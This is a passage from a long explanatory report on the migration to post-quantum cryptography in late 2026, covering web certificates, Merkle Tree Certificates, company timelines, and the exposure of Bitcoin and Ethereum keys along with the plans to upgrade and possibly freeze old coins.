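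Old devices also caused trouble during the move away from SHA-1. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay needed an exception from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to keep getting SHA-1 certificates, because thousands of its card terminals couldn't handle the newer kind.

Missing a single system that uses broken cryptography can leave an organisation open to attack. Researchers broke MD5, an older hash function, in practice in 2004. Microsoft stopped using it in the obvious places, but one of its licensing services still relied on it. Attackers exploited that service to forge a Microsoft certificate, and in 2012 investigators found that they had used it to pass off spying software called Flame as a genuine Windows update.

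### Whether the inventory has to come first

After December 2, security chiefs worried as much about finding staff time as about the technology. Gary Brickhouse, GuidePoint's security chief, told Alspach that security staff "frankly, are tied up with AI right now". Alspach adds that many experts expect the transition to take most organisations several years.

The new algorithms' larger keys and signatures will also cause failures that an organisation can't predict from an inventory. O'Shei expects them to overflow fixed-size buffers and split across network packets. On this view, an organisation learns what will break by testing the algorithms under real traffic, which it can't do while it is still compiling its inventory.

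Design & Reuse's *Why perfect crypto inventory stalls quantum readiness* takes a similar position in its title. The best argument for this position is that eavesdroppers can keep recording traffic throughout a two-year inventory, much of it from servers the organisation could have identified on the first day.

The most obvious systems may not be the most important ones to upgrade. The European company's website was among its easiest systems to upgrade, but the company put it in the third of four waves because the site's data doesn't need to stay secret for long. The mainframe was more urgent and far harder to understand. A company that upgraded only its website and announced that it was quantum-safe would have left more urgent systems vulnerable.

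Organisations can decide which changes need a thorough inventory first by checking what happens if the other side isn't ready. Hybrid key exchange normally falls back to the old method, so a hospital can switch it on for its website without first identifying every device that connects, watch for errors and switch it off if necessary. Removing an old root certificate has no such fallback. If the hospital has forgotten that its pumps trust that root, the pumps may lose their connection to the server, so it should remove the certificate only after a thorough inventory.

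The inventory doesn't have to be perfect before planning starts, either. Vought encourages agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless they are certain it is quantum-resistant. Under that rule, the hospital can put the billing script on its replacement list before anyone has worked out exactly what the script does.

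## How far the internet has moved to post-quantum cryptography

The web's migration is well advanced for keeping traffic secret but has barely begun for proving identity. In early December 2026, 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key establishment, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Those connections still relied on older signatures to show that the visitor had reached the right website. Website operators could not yet get post-quantum certificates that browsers would accept.

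### What the X25519MLKEM768 hybrid protects against

The usual method is X25519MLKEM768, which derives a connection's keys from two secrets, one from the X25519 elliptic-curve exchange and one from ML-KEM-768. Someone who records the traffic and later breaks X25519 still can't read it without also breaking ML-KEM-768.

The hybrid gives less protection against an attacker who is present during the connection. The attacker could delete the hybrid from the browser's list of options, leaving the two sides to agree on X25519 alone. The browser would normally notice, because the server signs the whole conversation, including that list. But an attacker who can forge the signature can get past this check, or pose as the server without breaking the key exchange.

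### How much traffic and how many servers use it

InfoQ (2025) reported that 29% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption at the start of 2025. According to Cloudflare, the share grew to 52% that year. It had passed 65% by April 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) set its earlier deadline of 2029. Since then, the share has grown by only about one percentage point a month.

These figures mostly measure how up to date people's browsers are. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains that Cloudflare has enabled the hybrid on every site it carries. When a connection lacks it, then, the visitor's software is usually too old. Chrome and Edge support the hybrid from version 131 and Firefox from version 132.

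Automated programs use post-quantum cryptography less often than people do. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which counts requests from both, puts the share with this protection at 57.3% for July to September 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. If the share for people was about 70% in those months, only about a third of automated requests had the protection.

Websites' own servers are further behind. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), Cloudflare reported on September 29 that roughly 70% of browser traffic to its network used the hybrid, but only about 15% of its customers' servers supported it for the connection from Cloudflare to the site.

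The first figure counts requests and the second counts servers, so the gap between them doesn't mean that 55% of visits lose their protection halfway. A shop with a million visitors a day and a club with ten might each have one server. If the 15% includes the busiest sites, most visits could be protected the whole way. But the lower figure is probably the better guide to servers outside the big networks, because their owners also have to update the software themselves.

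### Why larger signatures are a problem

The new signatures are much larger than the old ones, and a web connection needs several. Feisty Duck explains that a website's certificate contains one public key and three signatures, one from the certificate authority and two from public certificate logs. The server usually also sends an intermediate certificate, with another key and signature, and signs the conversation itself. That makes five signatures and two public keys:

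| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Five signatures and two keys (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 384 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 1,792 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 14,724 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 20,449 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 28,319 |

A server can normally send only about 14,600 bytes before it has to wait for the browser to acknowledge them, so the larger certificates would slow many connections. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping in ML-DSA would push the handshake past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks. Few website owners would accept that failure rate to prevent an attack that nobody has yet demonstrated.

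Signatures also seemed less urgent than secrecy until December. Browser makers' root programs decide whose certificates a browser trusts, and none was accepting ML-DSA roots when Let's Encrypt's staff discussed their options in *Post-Quantum-Crypto Roadmap*.

### Why one old key is enough for a forger

A post-quantum certificate does not protect a bank from impersonation while browsers still trust an authority with a P-256 key. An attacker who breaks that authority's key can issue another certificate in the bank's name, and browsers may accept it. Public certificate logs make this harder, because the attacker must either publish the fake certificate or forge the logs' signatures too. Upgrading key establishment, however, makes a connection safer as soon as both ends support the hybrid.

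Hurst counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys that Chrome still trusts, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations in its program. Google's certificate authority has the most work to do before Chrome's March 15 deadline, since its P-256 keys account for about 15% of all unexpired web certificates. Hurst, who founded that authority, says it chose P-256 because the smaller signatures made the web faster. The larger P-384 seemed to offer no extra protection against a quantum computer, the threat everyone was planning for.

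*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also dropping the standard. Hurst reports that Mozilla describes a significant advance in classical cryptanalysis of at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla's description is more direct evidence of an attack that runs on ordinary computers than anything in the NSA's list of algorithms. Hurst, who had read that list more cautiously than Valsorda, now says Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's reading.

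Chrome's rule doesn't apply to private authorities that an organisation has added to the browser, so a company that runs its own P-256 authority gets no warning page and no deadline. The rule also leaves RSA and P-384 roots in place, and browsers can't remove those until nearly every website has a replacement. In the meantime, a browser could remember which sites have post-quantum certificates and refuse older certificates from those sites, much as browsers already remember which sites require encryption.

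### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers and certificate authorities plan to avoid most of the extra data by signing certificates in large batches. A Merkle tree is a way of combining many hashes into one. With only four websites, A, B, C and D, a Merkle Tree Certificate would work like this:

1. The authority checks that each applicant controls its web address, then writes a record that links the address to a public key.
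2. It hashes each record. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and finally combines those two results into a single hash, the top of the tree.
3. The authority and at least one other trusted party sign the top, which covers the whole batch.
4. Browsers download the signed tops in the background, before anyone visits the sites.
5. When someone visits B, the server sends B's record, A's hash and the combined hash of C and D. The browser recalculates the top from these and checks that it matches.

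A false record for B would give a different top. Doubling the number of websites adds only one hash to the proof, so 23 hashes of 32 bytes are enough for about 8 million sites. These hashes total 736 bytes, compared with 7,260 bytes for three ML-DSA-44 signatures. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* also gives the 736-byte figure. The server must still send its own public key and sign the conversation, which brings the total to about 4,500 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 in the table. A browser that hasn't downloaded the latest tops needs a larger certificate with the full signatures.

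Google chose this design for Chrome in February 2026 and had no immediate plan at the time to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures. Chrome's original schedule was to start public infrastructure in the first quarter of 2027 and introduce a separate list of quantum-resistant roots in the third quarter (DigiCert, 2026). On December 3, Google wrote that it was working with certificate authorities to make the new certificates available "very early next year".

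Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets a target of early February for general availability. Let's Encrypt is the largest certificate authority on the web and issues certificates for free, so many small websites could get theirs from it.

| Date in 2027 | Planned step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Let's Encrypt offers the new certificates to everyone | Its own progress, browsers and root programs |
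| March 15 | Chrome stops trusting authorities' P-256 keys | Authorities reissuing certificates with other keys |
| End of March | Cloudflare is ready to issue the new certificates | Chrome's approval before the browser trusts them |
| Third quarter | Chrome opens its quantum-resistant list of roots | Google, which may now move sooner |

Even when a company is ready to issue post-quantum certificates, browsers still have to accept them. Cloudflare has applied to four root programs (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*), whose rules may differ. Apple requires three additional signatures from outside parties and certificates valid for seven days (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*). A hospital that installs certificates by hand would have to automate the process before it could use seven-day certificates.

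The February date looks ambitious. The first visible application from an outside authority to Chrome's test program came only in late July, according to *First External Operators Apply to Chrome’s Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* (2026). The underlying internet standard was also still a draft in December.

### SSH, messaging, VPNs and operating systems

SSH is ahead of the web in both key exchange and signatures. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, has used a post-quantum hybrid for key exchange by default since 2022, and Valsorda recommends its new ML-DSA and Ed25519 keys for signatures. An administrator often controls both ends of an SSH connection and can replace the keys without involving an outside authority.

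Messaging apps moved early because people's messages may stay sensitive for decades. Signal added post-quantum key establishment in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024. Both used hybrids, but at launch they still relied on elliptic curves to confirm users' identities.

VPNs, which carry a company's traffic through an encrypted tunnel, vary more in their post-quantum support. Cloudflare's service for IPsec, a standard used to connect offices, supports hybrid ML-KEM and works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. WireGuard, a popular newer protocol, has Curve25519 built into its design and offers no alternatives. Users can add a secret key that both ends already share, but someone has to distribute that key safely.

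Apple's operating systems have offered X25519MLKEM768 for web connections since September 2025. Microsoft's *Windows, TLS 1.3 and Post Quantum Crypto FAQ* covers hybrid connections in Windows. Microsoft is also testing ML-DSA certificates with certificate authorities. Randolph, Ahmad and Goodley introduced the program in October in *Post-quantum authentication* (2026). The certificates are for isolated test systems, and browsers don't trust them (Windows Forum, *Microsoft PQC TLS Pilot*, 2026).

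### What the eight companies have done themselves

The companies that urged everyone to move as soon as possible have made uneven progress of their own:

| Company | Examples of what it has deployed | Its own target date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hybrid key exchange in several cloud services, and ML-DSA signing in its key-management service | No company-wide date known |
| Anthropic | Few public details | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
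| Apple | Hybrids in iMessage and in its operating systems | No company-wide date known |
| Cloudflare | Hybrid key exchange for every site it carries, and post-quantum options for VPNs and customers' servers | End of 2027 |
| Google | Hybrid key exchange in Chrome and on its own servers | 2029, possibly now earlier |
| Microsoft | Hybrid key exchange in Edge and Windows, and a closed certificate pilot | 2029, possibly now earlier |
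| OpenAI | Few public details | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Oracle | ML-KEM and ML-DSA in the Java programming language | No company-wide date known |

ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026) gives Google's date. Microsoft brought its timeline forward in July (Muncaster, *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*, 2026) and now aims for adoption by 2029 (Design & Reuse, *Microsoft accelerates quantum-safe timeline for adoption by 2029*). Irei's *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (December 8, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies moving their deadlines up. It doesn't list Amazon, Apple or Oracle.

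Cloudflare has the most detailed public record. In April it planned to support ML-DSA authentication on connections to customers' servers by mid-2026 and Merkle Tree Certificates for visitors by mid-2027, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. It now offers ML-DSA authentication on those connections, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45*. It plans to issue the certificates in March 2027, about three months before its mid-2027 target. Its end-of-2027 goal covers its own products and infrastructure but not its customers' servers.

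Anthropic and OpenAI have the earliest dates, but both rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The two companies can't fully replace the old cryptography by mid-2027 unless those providers upgrade the services the companies use by then, well before the 2029 dates. Cloudflare also depends on suppliers, and plans to require critical ones to protect its data with PQC.

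All eight companies' public websites still depended on older signatures in December because browsers accepted alternatives only in trials. Google's decision on P-256 is the clearest case of a signatory taking on work to replace older signatures, since its own certificate authority has to replace more certificates than any other.

### What could change within weeks

Upgrading the 85% of Cloudflare customers' servers that didn't support the hybrid in September would bring the quickest large gain. OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many servers use, has offered X25519MLKEM768 by default since version 3.5, released in April 2025. For a well-maintained server, the change may take one software update and a day of testing. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a system that checks which methods a customer's server supports and prefers post-quantum ones, so the customer doesn't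 also have to change a setting at Cloudflare.

Authorities can also replace P-256 keys quickly if they have another set ready. Hurst found that SSL.com had 48 intermediate certificates on larger curves and only four on P-256, while Google's authority had nine on P-256 and none on a larger curve. Most website owners won't have to do anything, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before March 15 and their replacements will be signed with different keys.

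The last quarter of human traffic will take longer because it depends on people updating or replacing old phones and computers. Post-quantum certificates depend on even more parties. Certificate authorities need hardware that can safely store ML-DSA keys, browser makers must approve them, and the programs that renew certificates automatically need new code. Let's Encrypt has asked their developers to start now, before the standard is final.

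For equipment that can't be updated, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare suggests sending its traffic through a post-quantum tunnel, according to Help Net Security. For example, a hospital could put a small gateway in front of an old scanner and another in front of its records server. The tunnel would protect images between the gateways, but the scanner would still accept firmware with a forged signature.

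Retiring the old signatures everywhere will take longest. ADMIN Magazine reports that Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare expects the move to post-quantum authentication to take "years, not months" because every company depends on outside suppliers. He made that estimate before the December warning, which has shortened the companies' deadlines but hasn't removed those dependencies.

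## Cryptocurrencies and the 256-bit curves they rely on

If someone steals a website's private key, the owner can get a new certificate and browsers can reject the old one, but a cryptocurrency has nobody who can revoke a stolen key. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, is a public ledger of payments that thousands of independently run computers keep and check. Each amount on the ledger is usually tied to a public key or the hash of one, and whoever can make a matching signature can spend it. The signatures use secp256k1, a 256-bit curve of the kind that Valsorda suspects is much weaker than people believed.

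Someone who worked out a private key from the public one could sign a payment to themselves, and the network would accept it because the signature would be as valid as the owner's. No operator could reverse the payment or issue the victim a new key. Changing the signature algorithm is also hard. Developers can write new rules, but the rules take effect only if they are adopted by enough of the miners, who add payments to the ledger, and enough of the people who run the computers that check those payments. Every owner then has to move their own coins.

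Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, also uses secp256k1 for its accounts. The validators who approve new blocks sign with the pairing curve BLS12-381, which lets the network merge their signatures. An attacker who broke validators' keys could vote in their names. Ethereum also uses BLS12-381 to check large batches of data.

Bitcoin mining uses the hash function SHA-256 instead of a curve. The commentator Mark Moss said in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026) that the NSA's warning concerned Bitcoin's keys rather than its mining. A broken curve would let a thief spend other people's coins but not create extra ones.

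### Which coins show their public key

An attacker needs a public key, and many coins' keys aren't visible on the ledger. In 2009 Bitcoin's software recorded the full public key there when it paid a miner. Most later address types show only a hash until the owner spends the coins, which reveals the key.

| Type | Address starts with | When the public key appears |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-to-Public-Key (P2PK), common in 2009 and 2010 | No standard address | Always |
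| Pay-to-Public-Key-Hash (P2PKH) | 1 | On spending |
| Pay-to-Script-Hash (P2SH) | 3 | On spending |
| P2WPKH and P2WSH, newer hashed types from 2017 | bc1q | On spending |
| Taproot (P2TR), from 2021 | bc1p | Always |

Taproot's designers went back to showing a key because a hash takes up space and so many other coins were already exposed.

Reusing a Bitcoin address removes the protection of its hash. The first payment from the address reveals its public key, which exposes any coins still there or sent there later. Some exchanges have kept more than 100,000 bitcoin at a single reused address. Ethereum addresses are hashes too, but people usually keep one account for years, so the first payment from it exposes the whole balance from then on.

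Babbush and colleagues, the Google team that estimated the resources needed for a quantum attack on secp256k1, put the amount of bitcoin with exposed keys at about 6.9 million in 2026, roughly a third of all bitcoin in existence. About 1.7 million of the exposed bitcoin is in the old P2PK form, and address reuse accounts for most of the rest.

The other two-thirds of coins have their keys exposed only briefly, while a payment waits in public for a miner to include it in a block. Blocks arrive at random, about every ten minutes on average. An attack that took nine minutes, roughly what the Google team expects of a well-prepared quantum computer, would finish before the next block about 41% of the time. The thief could then offer miners a higher fee to include a rival payment instead. An attack that took months would be too slow for this and would threaten only coins whose keys stay public.

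The cost of an attack also determines which coins are worth stealing. Cook's middle estimate for a hypothetical cube-root attack is $100 million of energy per key. At that cost, a thief would lose money on a typical 2009 mining reward of 50 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million in early December. A reused address holding 100,000 bitcoin would be worth about $5 billion. Such addresses mostly belong to companies that can move their coins quickly.

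### The fall in price

Bitcoin was down 13% at 7:13 am Eastern time on Thursday, December 3, the morning after the warning. It fell as low as $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024, according to CoinMetrics data in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Early on Friday, CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) put the price near $51,700, 11.9% lower than a day before. A second fall took it to $44,392 at 1:01 pm on Saturday, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026).

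CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) reports an estimate from the data firm Glassnode that bitcoin holders realised about $4 billion in losses by selling on Thursday, the most on record for one day. Investors withdrew a net $715.6 million from US funds that hold bitcoin.

James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, thought fear about cryptography explained a significant part of the selling. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) relays a report that also blamed movements of very old coins and talk of higher US interest rates. Moss pointed to borrowed money and record withdrawals from bitcoin funds in November. When a bet made with borrowed money loses too much, the exchange closes it automatically, and these forced sales push the price down further. Estimates of such closures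 ranged from $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion.

The fall in Bitcoin's price doesn't show that an attack exists, because traders were reacting to the same public statements as everyone else. In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the price a "prediction market" on whether developers will upgrade Bitcoin before quantum computers arrive. On that view, a fall could reflect doubts about Bitcoin's ability to change, even if traders had learned nothing new about the curve.

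### The wallets from Bitcoin's first year

On the same Thursday, four wallets inactive since 2009 each moved 50 bitcoin to newer address types, according to a CoinDesk report by Omkar Godbole that Tsai quotes. The timing looked suspicious because these long-dormant coins were the kind that a thief with a new attack could reach.

The four were part of a larger wave. At 5:46 pm the analytics firm Chainalysis counted 27 transactions of 50 bitcoin each. All of them moved coins from P2PK to P2WSH, replacing a visible key with a hash. EconoTimes' *93 Early Bitcoin Rewards Send 4,650 BTC to New Addresses* (2026) counts 93 old mining rewards moving between 11:27 pm on December 2 and 7:51 am on December 4. None of the coins had reached an exchange by then. The fees totaled about $74, for coins worth roughly $240 million.

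The signatures don't show who moved the coins, since a thief's would also be valid. But an unverified analysis described by EconoTimes links the coins to one early miner who used ordinary processors. The miner was probably not Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. About 19% of this miner's blocks share a numerical trait associated with Satoshi's, which is what chance would produce, compared with about 34% of all blocks from the period.

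If the analysis is right, theft through a broken curve is unlikely. The 1.7 million bitcoin in P2PK form equal about 34,000 block rewards of 50 bitcoin each, and a thief who could break any key would have little reason to pick out one miner's. An owner with one old wallet file would move exactly those coins, but so would someone who had copied the file, and the ledger doesn't contain enough information to rule that out.

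The choice of new address is weaker evidence. Gabor Gurbacs, founder of the company OpenAssets, called such moves "very likely proactive cryptographic hygiene", but a thief would want to hide the key from other thieves just as a worried owner would, and might wait before selling.

Old coins also move when there is no warning. CoinDesk's *'Satoshi Era' Wallets Move $16M in Bitcoin After 15 Years of Dormancy* (2024) reports that five transactions each moved 50 bitcoin from early wallets on September 20, 2024. Miners had earned those coins in January 2009, and Bitcoin Magazine's *Satoshi Era Wallets Moved $16 Million Worth of Bitcoin* reports that blockchain analysis found no link to Satoshi. The December wave was larger, and Chainalysis recorded its busiest day for such coins in two years. The warning very likely prompted that wave, an explanation that requires only that the owner was following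 the news.

Reactions to the week's events differed. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that secp256k1 should "no longer be considered unconditionally safe". Michael Saylor, who leads Strategy, the company with the largest bitcoin holding, said nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical AI or quantum attack on Bitcoin's cryptography. Both can be right, because the curve named in the leaks is P-256, and an attack on it might not work on secp256k1.

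### Bitcoin's plan for new signatures

Late on Thursday afternoon, Antoine Poinsot and eight other Bitcoin developers made post-quantum signatures their top priority in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026). They cited the discoveries behind the US warning but wrote that they had only public information and were "not aware of any concrete attacks". By the end of January 2027, they intend to draft proposals for a signature scheme, the changes that let Bitcoin use it, and at least one new type of output (the ledger entry that holds coins).

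Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs) already cover some of the work. BIP-360 would create an output type similar to Taproot but without a visible public key. This would protect coins while they are unspent, but protecting them during a payment would require a new signature scheme.

A leading candidate is SHRINCS, a hash-based scheme. Its smallest signatures take 324 bytes, compared with 64 for a Taproot signature and 2,420 for ML-DSA-44. It saves space by having the wallet count its signatures and use a fresh one-time key for each. If a wallet loses count and uses the same key twice, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. A wallet restored from a backup therefore has to switch to much larger signatures that don't require a count.

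*Bitcoin’s Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem* (Smith, 2026) describes a design that pairs SHRINCS with P-521, one of the larger curves missing from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. Like P-384, P-521 would be only a stopgap, but its signatures are fairly small. Smith expects moving existing coins, keeping count of signatures and paying higher fees to be harder than choosing the algorithm.

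The nine-member Bitcoin Security Consortium, which includes BlackRock, Coinbase and Fidelity, has promised to fund, review and test the proposals, according to CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026). These companies hold a lot of bitcoin for customers, so their support should speed up testing and adoption, but they can't impose adoption. The proposals still had no activation date in early December, and Bitcoin's Taproot upgrade took almost four years from first proposal to activation.

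Moving the coins would take months more. Bitcoin's ledger has roughly 170 million separate unspent amounts, and spending them all would fill every block for about 80 days, even with no ordinary payments. Many are worth less than the fee to move them, so fewer would actually be moved, but a rush after a public break would still leave people waiting with their public keys exposed.

### Ethereum's earlier start

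Ethereum's plan was under way before the US warning. On November 23, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the network's development, made protection against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The foundation wants hash-based cryptography for accounts, validators and bulk data.

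Validators are the difficult part because hash-based signatures don't merge the way BLS12-381 signatures do. The Foundation aims to replace thousands of signatures with one short proof that a computer has checked them all. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that developers have built a proof method called WHIR into leanVM, the software meant to produce such proofs, and that research will continue beyond 2027.

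The Foundation aims to make all three parts quantum-resistant by December 2029. Drake hopes to finish a broader transition, which would also protect against attacks by AI, a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026). Either date may be too late if a classical attack on 256-bit curves becomes practical first.

Bitcoin's and Ethereum's preference for hash functions looks wise after Anthropic's lattice papers. Coinbase noted that the papers don't affect the signatures the two networks use today or the hash-based ones they are considering.

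### Coins whose owners never move them

A new signature scheme protects only the people who switch to it. Some owners can't switch because they have died or lost their keys, and Satoshi, who probably mined about a million bitcoin, may never return. *Crypto-Agility for Digital Assets and Blockchains* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that blockchains must be able to retire old algorithms as well as add new ones. Retiring secp256k1 would mean refusing signatures from owners who hadn't moved their coins.

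BIP-361, which Jameson Lopp and other developers drafted, would do this in stages. About three years after activation, people could no longer send coins to the old address types. Two years later, the network would reject the old signatures, which would freeze any coins left in those addresses.

Supporters of a freeze argue that without one, the coins would go to whoever breaks the curve first, possibly a hostile state, and that a sudden sale of a million bitcoin would hurt every other owner. Opponents reply that Bitcoin's main promise is that nobody can take your coins or stop you spending them. Someone in prison, or an heir who finds an old hard drive in 2035, would lose their coins through no fault of their own. Saylor rejects a freeze (Prior, 2026, *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*), and Smith lists "effective coin seizure" among the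 upgrade's main dangers.

One compromise would let owners recover frozen coins by proving that they know the seed phrase, the list of words from which most modern wallets derive their keys. A thief who computes a private key from a public key can't work backwards through the hash functions to the words. This wouldn't help owners of the oldest and most exposed coins, because wallets in 2009 had no seed phrases.

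Another compromise, called Hourglass, would limit how fast anyone could spend the old P2PK coins. At one output per block, spending 34,000 outputs would take about eight months. That would soften the effect on the price, but a thief would still get the coins.

The argument for a freeze is strongest if an attack is cheap. If each key costs $100 million to break, thieves will leave most 50-bitcoin rewards alone, and a freeze would hurt absent owners to prevent thefts that would lose money. Bitcoin's users can't tell which case applies while the method and its cost are secret.

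They may also fail to agree. A dispute over Satoshi's coins could split Bitcoin into two currencies, one where the old coins are frozen and one where anyone who can break the curve can spend them. Ethereum split in 2016, when most users accepted a rule change that took back stolen funds and a minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.
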